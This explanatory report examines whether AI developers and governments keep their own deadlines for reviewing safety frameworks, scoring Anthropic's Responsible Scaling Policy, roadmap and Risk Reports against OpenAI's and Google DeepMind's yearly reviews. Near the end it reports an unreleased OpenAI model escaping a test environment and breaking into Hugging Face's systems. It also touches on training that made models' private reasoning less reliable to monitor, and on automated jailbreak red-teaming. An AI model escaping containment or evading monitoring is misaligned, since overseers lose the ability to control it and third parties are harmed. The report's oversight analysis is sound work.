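# Do AI Companies and Governments Meet Their Own Deadlines for Reviewing and Updating AI Rules?

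## What counts as meeting a review deadline

AI companies and governments often set deadlines for reviewing a safety rule, changing it, or publishing something about it. These review deadlines can be fixed dates or recurring intervals. Companies set them in their own safety policies. Legislatures set them in statutes, usually for the agencies that apply the law and sometimes for the companies under it, and heads of government set them for their departments. Whether a company or government body has met a deadline depends a good deal on exactly what the deadline requires.

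Review dates matter because part of the case for the rules depends on them. Few people who write AI rules claim to have got them right. Google DeepMind described its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) as resting on "early and evolving research" and expected it to "evolve substantially". Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) also expects significant revision. This is reasonable while models change every few months and the science of testing them is young, but only if the revisions happen. A reader who accepts a vague threshold today because a better one should come next year is relying on the deadline. If next year's version never comes, the vague threshold stays in place.

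Both documents are frontier safety frameworks, which are companies' published policies on how they will test their most capable ("frontier") models for severe risks and what safeguards they will apply. A typical framework names a level of capability at which a model would become dangerous, such as being able to give a novice real help with a biological weapon. It commits the company to testing whether a model has reached that level and sets out what the company will do if it has, such as tighten security or hold back the release. The first such framework appeared in September 2023. Sixteen companies agreed to publish one at the AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting in May 2024. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

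### Reviewing, updating and publishing

A company can promise to review its policy, to update it, or to publish something. Outsiders can check some of these promises much more easily than others, although people don't clearly distinguish them in ordinary speech.

A review is an examination, which may change nothing and leave no trace. In the February 2025 version of its framework, Microsoft promised "an explicit discussion" every six months on how the text might need to improve. An outsider can't tell from the framework alone whether the discussion due in August 2025 took place. An update changes the text, so anyone can compare the new version with the old one and date it. A promise to publish by a named day is the easiest to check, because anyone can see whether the document is on the website that day.

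Most frameworks contain few promises that an outsider could tie to a date. Of the twelve companies whose policies METR compared, five set an interval for revisiting the policy itself, and four of those promise only a review. OpenAI will "review and potentially update" its framework at least once a year. Amazon will "revisit" its own at least annually and update it as necessary. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, promises a yearly external review, and Microsoft promised a discussion every six months. Only Google DeepMind promised, in its September 2025 version, that the text itself would be "updated at least once a year", and the April 2026 version replaced "updated" with "reviewed". The other seven companies give no interval. Meta expects to update its framework "in the future" and the South Korean company Naver will update its own "continuously", so neither has set a deadline that it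 could miss.

Microsoft's current framework contains promises of both sorts. The company will hold its internal discussion at least every twelve months, and it will publish material revisions within 30 days of adopting them. To check the second promise to the day, outsiders would need to know both the due date and the publication date. But the 30 days run from adoption, which happens inside the company, and the published file is dated only "February 2026".

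Published updates can be hard to date too. For *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version he could retrieve of the twelve developers' frameworks. He found nine files that companies had replaced with changed text at the same address, or under the same version label, without a new identifier. Most of the changes were trivial, such as a corrected surname in the acknowledgements, but Meta's narrowed the scope of its framework. A copy from late March 2025 lacked a few words that the February copy had in its statement of scope, and without them the framework no longer covered models that merely match the frontier. Both copies were labelled 1.1, so anyone checking version numbers would have recorded no update.

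So a check depends on somebody keeping dated copies. A public tracker is a published list of promises, due dates and outcomes, kept by the body that made the promises or by outsiders. Several partial ones exist. Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework*, a page on the company's website, lists the framework's four versions with their dates. METR's list *Frontier AI Safety Policies* has fields for each policy's publication and latest update. The Midas Project, a nonprofit, runs an AI Policy Watchtower that logs edits to company policies, including unannounced ones. These trackers record what companies published or changed. A full tracker would also show, beside each entry, what the company had promised and by when.

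### Dates, events and who sets them

The deadlines discussed so far are calendar deadlines, which fall on a date or recur at a regular interval. Frameworks also contain event triggers, which make a review or update due when a certain event occurs. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, has an unusually precise trigger. If a model scores above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming skill, at the end of a training run, Magic must add a full set of dangerous-capability tests to its policy before it develops such models much further or releases them to the public. G42 will update its framework once a model reaches one of its capability thresholds. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) combines both types, requiring a review at least once a year, and sooner if the company has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the framework, or its own adherence to it, has become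 inadequate.

A good argument for event triggers is that capabilities can advance at any time, so a yearly review in March is little use if the worrying model arrives in April. The weakness of these triggers is that the company usually controls the evidence that the event has happened. Only Magic sees the benchmark score of an unreleased Magic model, and the company may also raise the threshold with its board's approval. Google DeepMind's trigger depends on what the company has grounds to believe. Outsiders may not know whether a company did a review by a calendar deadline, but with most event triggers they also don't know when the review was due. Making the review due at the event or a calendar date, whichever comes first, keeps the speed of the trigger and sets a deadline even if no one notices the event.

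Who can change the deadline also matters. A company that sets its own can change it by editing a document. In February 2026 Microsoft lengthened the interval for its internal discussion from six months to twelve. Its changelog entry reads "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations" and doesn't mention that the interval got longer. By then California and the EU's code of practice both called for a yearly review. If the entry is accurate, Microsoft loosened a stricter voluntary commitment to match a legal minimum. This is a single case, but other legal minimums could have the same effect.

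An agency with a statutory deadline, by contrast, cannot lawfully move the date unless the law lets it. If the legislature moves the date, it does so through a public, dated amendment. But statutes often set no consequence for lateness. A legislature can add one with a default trigger, a consequence that takes effect automatically if the deadline passes without action. For example, an industry standard might apply if the agency has issued no standard of its own by 1 July. A sunset clause makes the rule itself expire on a set date unless the legislature or agency renews it.

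### Scoring the outcome

A deadline can go seven ways.

| Score | What happened |
|---|---|
| Met | The promised review, update or publication came on or before the due date. |
| Met late | It came after the due date. The lag, in days, goes with the score. |
| Rescheduled before the date | The body set a later date, or a longer interval, while the old date still lay ahead. |
| Rescheduled after the date | The body let the date pass and then set a new one. |
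| Replaced by a different promise | The body dropped the promise and made one of another kind, for example a review in place of an update. |
| Not met | The date passed and nothing came. |
| Cannot be verified | Public evidence does not settle whether the body delivered. |

The lag is the number of days from the original due date to delivery. Suppose an agency owes a report on 1 June, announces on 1 May that it will deliver on 1 September instead, and does so. The score is "rescheduled before the date", and the lag is 92 days. Delivery after the original date is slippage, even if a new date was announced first. The score credits the early announcement because it gave people who were planning around the report a month's warning, while a body that resets the date only after missing it gives them none. Where a promise reads "at least once a year", the year runs from the last version. Where a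 document gives only a month, the last day of that month counts, which is the most lenient reading when the month is the due date.

The last score in the table, for deadlines whose outcome cannot be determined from public information, needs some defence, because a stricter scheme would count them as "not met". *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on commitments from 2023, using only what the companies had disclosed. The average score was 53%. On the security of model weights, the files that make up a trained model, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies got zero. Under such a rubric, a company that guards its weights well but publishes nothing about it gets the same zero as a company that leaves them unprotected. That is a fair way to press companies to disclose, and the study does argue that they should disclose in a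 form others can verify, but it overstates what is known about their conduct. A separate score has two drawbacks. A body can avoid ever being scored "not met" by promising only things that outsiders cannot check, and the deadlines with a known outcome are not a random sample of all deadlines.

A review or update meets its deadline only if it arrives on time and contains what was promised. A company that promised a changelog with every new version has to include one each time. If an agency promised an assessment of costs, a press release on the due date does not count. The content requirement does not cover quality, and if the promise named no content, almost any change to the text is enough.

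It is still hard to apply, because organizations describe their own revisions loosely. Microsoft's February 2026 changelog has six entries. Zhu counted 21 material changes in that revision and judged that the changelog properly identified three. He counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, threshold, responsible actor, strength, disclosure or consequence. Across eight revisions for which companies had published some account, he estimated that 64% of material changes were unidentified, or 30% if an account gets credit for naming the kind of commitment that changed. Language models did the first pass of the coding, no second person checked Zhu's decisions, and the coders disagreed most about when to give that partial credit. Which figure is right depends on how much work readers should have to do to identify a change, but even 30% is a large share.

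Updating a provisional rule on time shows that the deadline was met, but not that the rule improved. Of 306 material changes that Zhu traced in existing commitments, 230 weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework. (That count excludes 173 new commitments.) Some of the weakening may be sensible correction of rules that were too strict or badly drafted. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and found a median of 18%, points out that outsiders cannot easily tell adaptation from retreat without changelogs and reasons.

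### One year under two promises

Whether a company has met a review deadline can depend on how the deadline is worded, as an invented case shows. A company publishes version 1 of its framework on 1 March 2024. On 20 February 2025 its safety staff spend a day on the text, decide that it still holds, and publish nothing. In the spring a new model does unexpectedly well on a biology test, and on 10 June 2025 the company publishes version 2, with new thresholds and a changelog that does not mention the February meeting.

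Suppose version 1 had promised to "review this framework at least once a year". The review would have been due by 1 March 2025 and took place nine days early, so the company would have kept its promise. But outsiders saw nothing until June, and what they saw then didn't show that a review had taken place in February, so the score would be "cannot be verified". It would rise to "met" if the changelog recorded the meeting and its date, though only on the company's own testimony.

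Suppose instead that version 1 had promised to "publish an updated version at least once a year". The same conduct would then count as "met late", with a lag of 101 days. If the company had announced in January that version 2 would come in June, it would count as "rescheduled before the date", still with a lag of 101 days.

The second wording is much easier to check, but not obviously better. The company could have fully met it on 28 February by correcting a few commas and labelling the result version 2, which would not have made the framework any safer, whereas the February meeting was a real review that happened to change nothing. A promise to publish a dated note of the review's conclusions by 1 March each year, even if nothing needed to change, would have been better than either wording. The company would then have had to write perhaps a page after its February meeting, and anyone could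 have checked on 1 March whether it had.

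## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: test intervals, Risk Reports and dated goals

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. By July 2026 it had issued eight more versions, five of them that year, but it is less clear whether the company has kept to the policy's dates, because several revisions changed them. Outsiders can follow most of this history because Anthropic keeps the old versions online and logs its changes by date.

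### Three days late

The 2023 policy called for a round of dangerous-capability tests at least every three months. In October 2024, when Anthropic released version 2.0 and reviewed its first year under the policy, it disclosed that it had finished the most recent round three days late. This counts as "met late", though the delay is unlikely to have affected safety. But version 2.0 also lengthened the interval to six months.

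Anthropic's reason was that the extra days had improved the tests by giving its staff time to work on elicitation, which means getting a model to show everything it can do. In the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which also covers earlier versions, the company adds that the three-month cycle had forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing and better methods. In October 2024 it also admitted that some tests had left out basic techniques such as best-of-N, which takes the best of several attempts, and chain-of-thought, which lets the model reason step by step. This fits Anthropic's account, because people short of time are more likely to skip such techniques, and tests without them can make a model look weaker than it is.

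The change can also be read less charitably. Anthropic missed a deadline by three days and, in the same update that disclosed the miss, lengthened the interval between tests by three months. More staff might have closed the gaps in elicitation just as well as more time. The longer interval also has a drawback, because a model already in use keeps gaining capabilities from fine-tuning and better tools between tests. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a general argument about keeping commitments, though he is discussing the policy's capability thresholds. He wants companies to honour a rule, "because that is what commitments are for", even where they think that the case "should not count".

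The quality argument is probably sound, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made it before missing the deadline. Anthropic could also have kept a short quarterly test and moved only the full round to every six months.

### The promise to define ASL-4

The 2023 policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, which require stricter safeguards as a model's capabilities become more dangerous. It described ASL-2, where Anthropic placed its models at the time, and ASL-3. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before training a model that reached ASL-3. It would therefore write the ASL-4 rules before it had a finished ASL-3 model to sell, which would give it a commercial reason to make them loose.

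Anthropic dropped this promise in version 2.1, on 31 March 2025. It argued that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", so defining a whole level in advance added needless complexity. Instead, it promised to reconsider its full list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. On 22 May 2025, 52 days later, it released Claude Opus 4 and, as a precaution, applied ASL-3 safeguards for the first time.

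The score is "replaced by a different promise". It is harder to determine whether Anthropic replaced the promise before or after it fell due. The event trigger was the training of an ASL-3 model, not its release, and Opus 4 was presumably in training by the end of March. Only Anthropic could say when, or whether, Opus 4 met the old trigger.

Version 2.1 included part of what a definition of ASL-4 would have covered. It added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons, split the threshold for automated AI research in two, and gave more detail on the safeguards for each of the two. But the policy no longer required Anthropic to finish the work by a particular event.

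A smaller change followed on 14 May, eight days before the Opus 4 release. Under version 2.2, ASL-3 security no longer has to withstand attacks by any sophisticated insiders, whereas the earlier text had excluded only those working for a state. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users with unguarded access. That may well be right, but a requirement does little to hold a company to a schedule if the company can relax it days before it applies.

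Anthropic has since stopped defining future levels. It found lists of controls for models that don't exist yet "overly rigid", and now uses the ASL labels only for the safeguards it already has.

### Version 3.0

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, explains that the RSP had been based on a commitment to stop developing and deploying models if Anthropic couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the unconditional form of that commitment.

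Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while the rest carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. So the policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to delay its models in some circumstances, for example if it is about to have a model that could automate AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor is close.

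Version 3.0 also introduced two documents with deadlines. Anthropic is to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, setting out how dangerous it judges its models to be and whether it thinks the benefits justify the risk. It is also to maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals with target dates for security, safeguards against misuse, model alignment and public policy. Anthropic describes these as "not hard commitments but rather public goals", but it does promise to grade its own progress openly.

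### Two Risk Reports

Anthropic published the first Risk Report on 24 February 2026, together with version 3.0, and the second 171 days later, on 14 August. Axios covered the second report that day in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Six months would have ended on 24 August, so the report came ten days early and scores "met". No third report seems to have appeared by early December 2026, and none is due until 14 February 2027. Anthropic restated the three-to-six-month cycle in October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

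Anthropic has kept the same interval between reports but relaxed what they must cover. Under version 3.4, which took effect 37 days before the second report, a Risk Report may describe the company's models as they stood up to 30 days before publication. The August report used the full 30 days, with a coverage date of 15 July. Anthropic expected the change to make it easier to be thorough, since staff would no longer have to add very recent developments at short notice. That is reasonable for a 186-page document, but just before a new report comes out, the newest information the public can count on may be seven months old.

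The second report disclosed much that Anthropic had no obvious need to reveal. According to Mowshowitz, the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", and revised one of its February judgements in the same direction. It disclosed that for almost a year it had run traffic from a contractor, some 133 million exchanges, without the filters that block help with biological weapons. It also reported that it had repeatedly exposed its models' private reasoning to the scoring used in training, which makes that reasoning a less reliable guide to what a model is doing. Mowshowitz had doubted that the reports would be worth much, and wrote in August that he had been wrong. The fixed schedule gave Anthropic a regular occasion to report bad news, which it used here, though a schedule can't make a company candid.

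In its February *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic promised that later reports would review progress on safeguards. The August *Risk Report* (2026) roughly fulfils that promise. It opens with the changes to the RSP since February, and Mowshowitz found that it reported "some marginal progress" towards the security and monitoring goals.

In February, the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons covered models that could "significantly help" a group with moderate resources. In May, between the two reports, version 3.3 changed this to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expert skill. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) points out that Anthropic then reported in August, 80 days after the change, that its models may give significant uplift to such groups but do not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording,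 Anthropic might have had to report a crossing, which would have obliged it to extend its ASL-3 protections to more kinds of use. Anthropic says the new wording tracks the real danger better. Mowshowitz now takes it for granted that a company will be willing to rewrite a threshold in such cases, but argues that the bar for doing so should be much higher when an event is pending. Publishing a report on time means less if the company can change what it has to report shortly before the deadline.

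Version 3.4 also requires Anthropic to publish an analysis of an internal model within 30 days of determining that the model poses significantly greater risks than any the company has publicly analysed. The August report revealed "Model 2", which is used only inside Anthropic and is somewhat more capable than the company's best public model. Based on that description, Model 2 may never have triggered the requirement, but outsiders cannot check because the 30 days run from Anthropic's own determination.

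The other safeguard on the reports is external review, which the policy requires only when a report covers a model that could automate AI research and omits information that a safety researcher would need. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of Anthropic's directors, has also been able to demand a review, but by August it had not done so. METR reviewed one section of each report anyway. METR (2026) published its review of the February report's section on automated research on 8 May, with a second version to match changes that it expected Anthropic to make to the public text. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reviewed the August report's section on misaligned models 67 days after the report was published. They call their review "relatively lightweight"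 and note that Anthropic had the right to veto it, though the company redacted nothing. In a required review, the policy would bar Anthropic from restricting anything except confidential information, and the company would ask for comments within 30 days. METR's reviews therefore missed no deadline, but they were not the full review that the policy describes.

### The roadmap, goal by goal

Anthropic set its first roadmap goals on 19 February 2026. It logs every change at the top of the roadmap and moves finished or altered goals to an archive, *Previous goals*, which keeps the original wording, the target date and, for most goals, how confident the company was of success. The table shows how each dated goal stood against its original date in early December 2026.

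| Goal | Original date | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Done "by April 2nd" | Met, or late by 1 day |
| Finish an internal report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March | Met |
| Set a follow-up goal on data retention, or announce that there won't be one | 11 May 2026 | Announced on 5 May that there would be none | Met |
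| Phase 1 of a mock high-security research environment | 15 May 2026 | Moved on 5 May to 30 September | Rescheduled before the date, lag 138 days |
| Publish policy proposals for governing advanced AI | 1 July 2026 | Declared complete on 8 July | Met, or late by at most 7 days |
| Prototype a way to prove which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Completed on 30 September | Met |
| Keep training in line with Claude's constitution, and test for it | 1 October 2026 | Partly done, retired on 19 October | Not met in full |
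| Automated red-teaming that beats human bounty hunters | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October 2026 | Met, 87 days early |
| Policy proposal on embedded outside evaluators | 15 December 2026 | Open | Not yet due |
| Automated investigation of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Open | Not yet due |
| Central records of all critical AI development, with AI checking them | 1 January 2027 | Open | Not yet due |
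| Policy framework on the pace of AI development, or reasons for not publishing one | 15 January 2027 | Open | Not yet due |
| A broad programme of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open | Not yet due |

Nearly all of these scores are based on Anthropic's own account. Outsiders can read the policy proposals but not the internal report on data retention.

Anthropic moved the date of only one goal, the mock research environment. Phase 1 was to be an inventory of the components the company would need to work under extreme security, with a first estimate of costs and timelines. Ten days before it was due, Anthropic postponed it by four and a half months so that staff could work on the broad security programme instead, which it expected to do more for safety. Anthropic gave this reason publicly and in advance, as a company should when it moves a date. The new deadline of 30 September also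 falls just within the goal set in February, which allowed each project six months from 1 April to produce a working answer.

What Anthropic delivered is a little less clear. On 19 October the company wrote that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the project. It had built a prototype, drawn up an inventory of controls and begun to put them into production, but it had given little attention to physical security, which the goal also covered. "Broadly achieved" is fair, if perhaps slightly generous. The company did not mention timelines in its log entry. The archive lists the project as "Completed September 30, 2026" and repeats the fuller account below that status. It also keeps the version of the goal with the May date, so readers can calculate the 138 days between that date and the listed completion date.

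The constitution goal had the weakest outcome. Claude's constitution sets out the character and principles that Anthropic wants its models to have. The company had promised to keep the public text current, check a representative sample of its training data against it, and "thoroughly red-team" (try to find flaws in) its arguments that its models are well aligned. It kept the text current, but stopped routinely running the data check because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. It red-teamed the arguments, but "not as extensively as we had intended". Eighteen days after the target date, it retired the goal while it considers better ones for alignment.

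Stopping a check that finds nothing can be a good decision, and Anthropic reran this one on another sample, again without a result, before retiring the goal. But the roadmap now has no dated alignment goal except a standing promise to update the public constitution within 90 days of certain events. Anthropic had loosened that promise too. Until July, the 90 days ran from a relevant internal update, but they now run from the deployment of a model trained on the new text, which would normally come later. The company logged this change as a clarification. Version 3.4 still lists alignment assessments with serious red-teaming, without a date, as something Anthropic will do before its models can automate AI research, which could be as early as the start of 2027 according to the roadmap.

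The roadmap worked much better for the red-teaming goal. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" in this goal because it depended on research that might fail. The company built a system that looks for jailbreaks, or ways around a model's safeguards, and compared it with the people who had taken part in its paid bounty programmes between April and September. Across 24 pairings of eight test questions with three generations of filters, the system matched the best human entry once and beat it 23 times. It took a day or two each time, while the humans took weeks or months. The original goal was to match the participants' collective ability, which isn't quite the same as beating the best single entry on each question. Anthropic judged that the system's findings were also more substantial taken together, which was the test it had set, and has promised to publish more detail.

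The roadmap is an unusually complete public tracker, and it includes the original wording of goals that Anthropic has since changed. Its main practical fault is slow reporting. Five of the log's twelve entries are from 19 October, including those for goals due on 30 September and 1 October, so anyone who checked the page in the first half of October would have found no outcomes for goals whose dates had passed. For a time, until 29 July, the Phase 1 deadline was also 15 September in the main text but 30 September in the log. Anthropic also assesses its own progress. An outside tracker would probably have listed the constitution goal as partly missed. Anthropic avoids that description, although it reports the facts that support it.

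### The yearly compliance review

Under the RSP, Anthropic will commission a third party "on approximately an annual basis" to assess whether the company has kept to the policy's main procedural commitments. The assessment would cover matters such as whether the Risk Reports came on time and whether the right people approved them, but not whether Anthropic's models are safe.

There is no public sign that such a review has taken place. The promise dates back to version 2.0, so the first review would have been due around October 2025. If the rewrite reset the schedule, it is due around February 2027. Anthropic promised to commission the review but not to publish the result or announce that a review had happened, so the score is "cannot be verified". METR's reviews of the Risk Reports are not a substitute, because they judge the company's reasoning about risk.

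This is the easiest promise in the policy to make checkable, since a line in the log with the reviewer's name, the date and the number of lapses would be enough. Anthropic published its own list of lapses in October 2024, so it evidently doesn't consider such information too sensitive to release. It has also taken on another yearly deadline, as its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) is to be the first of an annual series with commentary from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, though the report measures the company against its charter, not the RSP. California law and the EU's code of practice add further yearly duties.

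### Do revisable goals bind?

The case for the rewrite is partly that rigid rules can harm safety work. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the work at Anthropic welcomes the end of old requirements that "were distorting our safety efforts". The three-month test interval is plausibly one of these, since the company says it led to more tests and worse ones. The post also accepts that Anthropic had led many people to read the old policy as a promise to pause alone if necessary. On this view, a policy with weaker promises that the company will keep is more honest than a strict one it would abandon under pressure.

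Anthropic also argues that public goals act as a "forcing function". Safety work often needs several departments to cooperate, sometimes in ways that set back product work, and it tends to lose out to whatever is more urgent. A date visible inside and outside the company makes that safety work harder to put off. As evidence, Anthropic cites the RSP's success in getting its ASL-3 protections built.

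That example doesn't quite support the conclusion. Anthropic built those protections under the old policy, when it would have had to hold back a model if they weren't ready. The threat to a product launch, rather than the publicity, may have forced the work. The roadmap attaches no such consequence to its dates. Anthropic's handling of the data-retention goal also casts doubt on the conclusion. When it declined in May to set a follow-up goal, it explained that a separate date would not be "helpful as a forcing function" because other internal processes would serve that purpose. They may, but outsiders can't see those processes.

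The objection to this design is that goals the company can revise at will bind it to very little. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called the new text "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and noted that the roadmap's further plans are "fully subject to change". Changing the RSP requires approval from Anthropic's board, in consultation with the Trust, and a published record of the differences, but the policy sets no such procedure for moving a date on the roadmap. Anthropic says only that it will "strive to avoid" making goals less ambitious because it can't carry them out. The May rescheduling shows how hard that is to check. Anthropic said it had chosen to use its staff elsewhere, but outsiders can't easily tell such a choice from a staff shortage.

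The record so far is better than one would expect from the objection. Seven goals had fallen due by early December 2026. Anthropic delivered five on time or within about a week, changed the date of one in advance and fell short on one. But several were easy. Anthropic was "highly confident" of meeting the two due on 1 April, and it could meet another by announcing that it would do nothing more. When a goal competed with other work for staff, Anthropic delayed the goal.

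The older, firmer promises did not hold much better. Anthropic doubled the test interval after one short overrun, and withdrew the ASL-4 promise weeks before it first used ASL-3 safeguards. It had written both rules itself and was free to change them, even though it called them commitments. The main thing the rewrite dropped was the promise to pause, which Anthropic never had to carry out, so nobody knows whether it would have kept it.

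The two goals due on 1 January 2027 should be more informative. One of them, keeping central records of all critical AI development, will need sustained work from people in many departments who also have models to ship. The forcing function is supposed to help in that situation.

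## OpenAI and Google DeepMind: the promise of a yearly framework review

Most of Anthropic's dates apply to tests, reports and goals, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each set a yearly deadline for reviewing the framework itself. In version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promises to "review and potentially update" the text at least once a year. Google DeepMind wrote in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) that the text "will be reviewed at least once a year". Neither promise requires the company to change anything or to announce that a review has happened.

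Google DeepMind has nonetheless issued a new version of its framework roughly every eight months. OpenAI has left version 2 of its own in place since April 2025, and in September 2026 it released a model that it had rated at the framework's highest danger level.

### The two publication records

| Company | Version | Published | Days since the previous version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | |
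| Google DeepMind | 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | 263 |
| Google DeepMind | 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | 230 |
| Google DeepMind | 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | 207 |
| OpenAI | 1 | December 2023 | |
| OpenAI | 2 | 15 April 2025 | At least 471 |

Google DeepMind has updated its framework three times, each time less than nine months after the previous version. In version 3.0 it promised a yearly update, which made the next version due by 22 September 2026. Version 3.1 came out 158 days early, so the score is "met". The earlier updates also made substantive changes. In version 2.0 Google DeepMind recommended a level of security for each dangerous capability, and in version 3.0 it added a threshold for models that could be used to manipulate people.

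The switch from "updated" to "reviewed" in version 3.1 counts as "replaced by a different promise". Under the old wording, Google DeepMind would have had to update its framework by 17 April 2027, but now it only has to review it. The company was well ahead of schedule when it made the change, so it wasn't avoiding a deadline it was about to miss. Anthropic, by contrast, lengthened its test interval after an overrun. The new wording also lets Google DeepMind avoid token edits in years when nothing needs to change, but the company didn't promise to publish each review's conclusions instead.

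Google DeepMind's one other target, set when it introduced the framework in May 2024, was to put the first version into practice by early 2025. On 4 February 2025 it announced that it had built the framework into its safety and governance processes for evaluating models such as Gemini 2.0. This report therefore scores the target as "met", based on the company's own account. The company gave little detail and did not report which parts of the framework were working. It also replaced the first version with the second on the same day, so outsiders had little chance to compare what it had put in place with what the first version required.

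OpenAI took about sixteen months to replace the first version of its Preparedness Framework, and it made substantial changes. It cut the levels of risk from four to two, moved persuasion out of the framework and made AI self-improvement a separate category. OpenAI announced version 2 in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), where it called the framework "a living document" that it expected to keep updating.

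### Why silence does not show a breach

OpenAI's first yearly review was due on 15 April 2026, but the company doesn't appear to have reported one. It could have done so in May, when it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), a separate document that covers its legal duties in California and the EU and has its own yearly assessment. OpenAI wrote there that it would "continue to use and evolve" the Preparedness Framework, but didn't say whether it had reviewed it. No version 3 seems to have appeared by early December 2026, when version 2 was almost 600 days old.

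None of this shows that OpenAI broke its promise. The word "potentially" allows for a review that changes nothing. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from several parts of the company, considers proposed changes to the framework and makes a recommendation to the chief executive or a delegate, who decides. All of that can happen in private. OpenAI promised to publish test results with its major releases, but it made no similar promise about reviews of the framework. If the group briefly reviewed the text in March 2026 and found it sufficient, OpenAI kept its promise. The score is therefore "cannot be verified".

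OpenAI did look closely at one part of the text that year, because of a dispute. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that logs edits to company policies, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the framework required. The model had reached the framework's "High" threshold for cybersecurity. Version 2 requires protections against misalignment, meaning the model itself acting harmfully, before OpenAI uses a High cyber model widely inside the company. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the requirement, which applied only to models that combined High cyber capability with the ability to act on their own for long periods. Version 2 includes that condition in its description of the risk but not in its list of required safeguards.

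OpenAI conceded that its wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex. But it didn't change the framework, so anyone who reads only the framework still finds the ambiguous wording. If OpenAI reviewed the text in the two months left before the deadline, it chose to keep a clause it had publicly called ambiguous. The company may have thought the safety report was enough, but the unchanged clause is slight evidence that no thorough review took place.

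If Google DeepMind published nothing by 17 April 2027, it would be as hard to assess as OpenAI. The two companies now make almost the same promise about timing, and Google DeepMind has the better record because it has published more than version 3.1 of its framework would require.

### The update OpenAI expected to make

Version 2 also contains an event trigger, which has left much more evidence. OpenAI tracks dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and sets two thresholds for each. A model reaches the High threshold if it makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and the Critical threshold if it opens up a new one. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in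 many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

For High models, OpenAI gives several pages of security controls and example safeguards, with ways to test them. It gives no comparable standard for Critical models. It requires safeguards for those models during development as well as before release, and in all three categories it says it must "halt further development" until it has specified what would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI wrote that it had no Critical models yet and added that "we expect to further update this Preparedness Framework before reaching such a level".

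OpenAI can fairly describe "we expect to" as a forecast, which can turn out wrong without anyone having broken a promise. It wrote "we will" about the yearly review and "require" about the safeguards for High models, so the weaker wording here looks deliberate.

But OpenAI was forecasting its own behaviour. It decides both when to publish a new version and how fast to develop its models, so it could have made the forecast come true by waiting. Readers in April 2025 also had a reason to rely on the statement. The framework had no safeguards for the most dangerous models, which was acceptable for the time being because OpenAI expected to write them before it had such a model. The statement is best treated as a declared intention, weaker than a commitment but definite enough to check, because OpenAI named both the action and the event that the action should precede.

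### From the first warning to the release of Astra

In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In response, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks. OpenAI's tests of Astra, a different model it was preparing for release, soon raised a separate concern.

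On the night of 6 August OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It said it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, was monitoring every use of the model as an agent, and would ask government agencies and safety organisations to test it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. OpenAI did not mention updating the framework.

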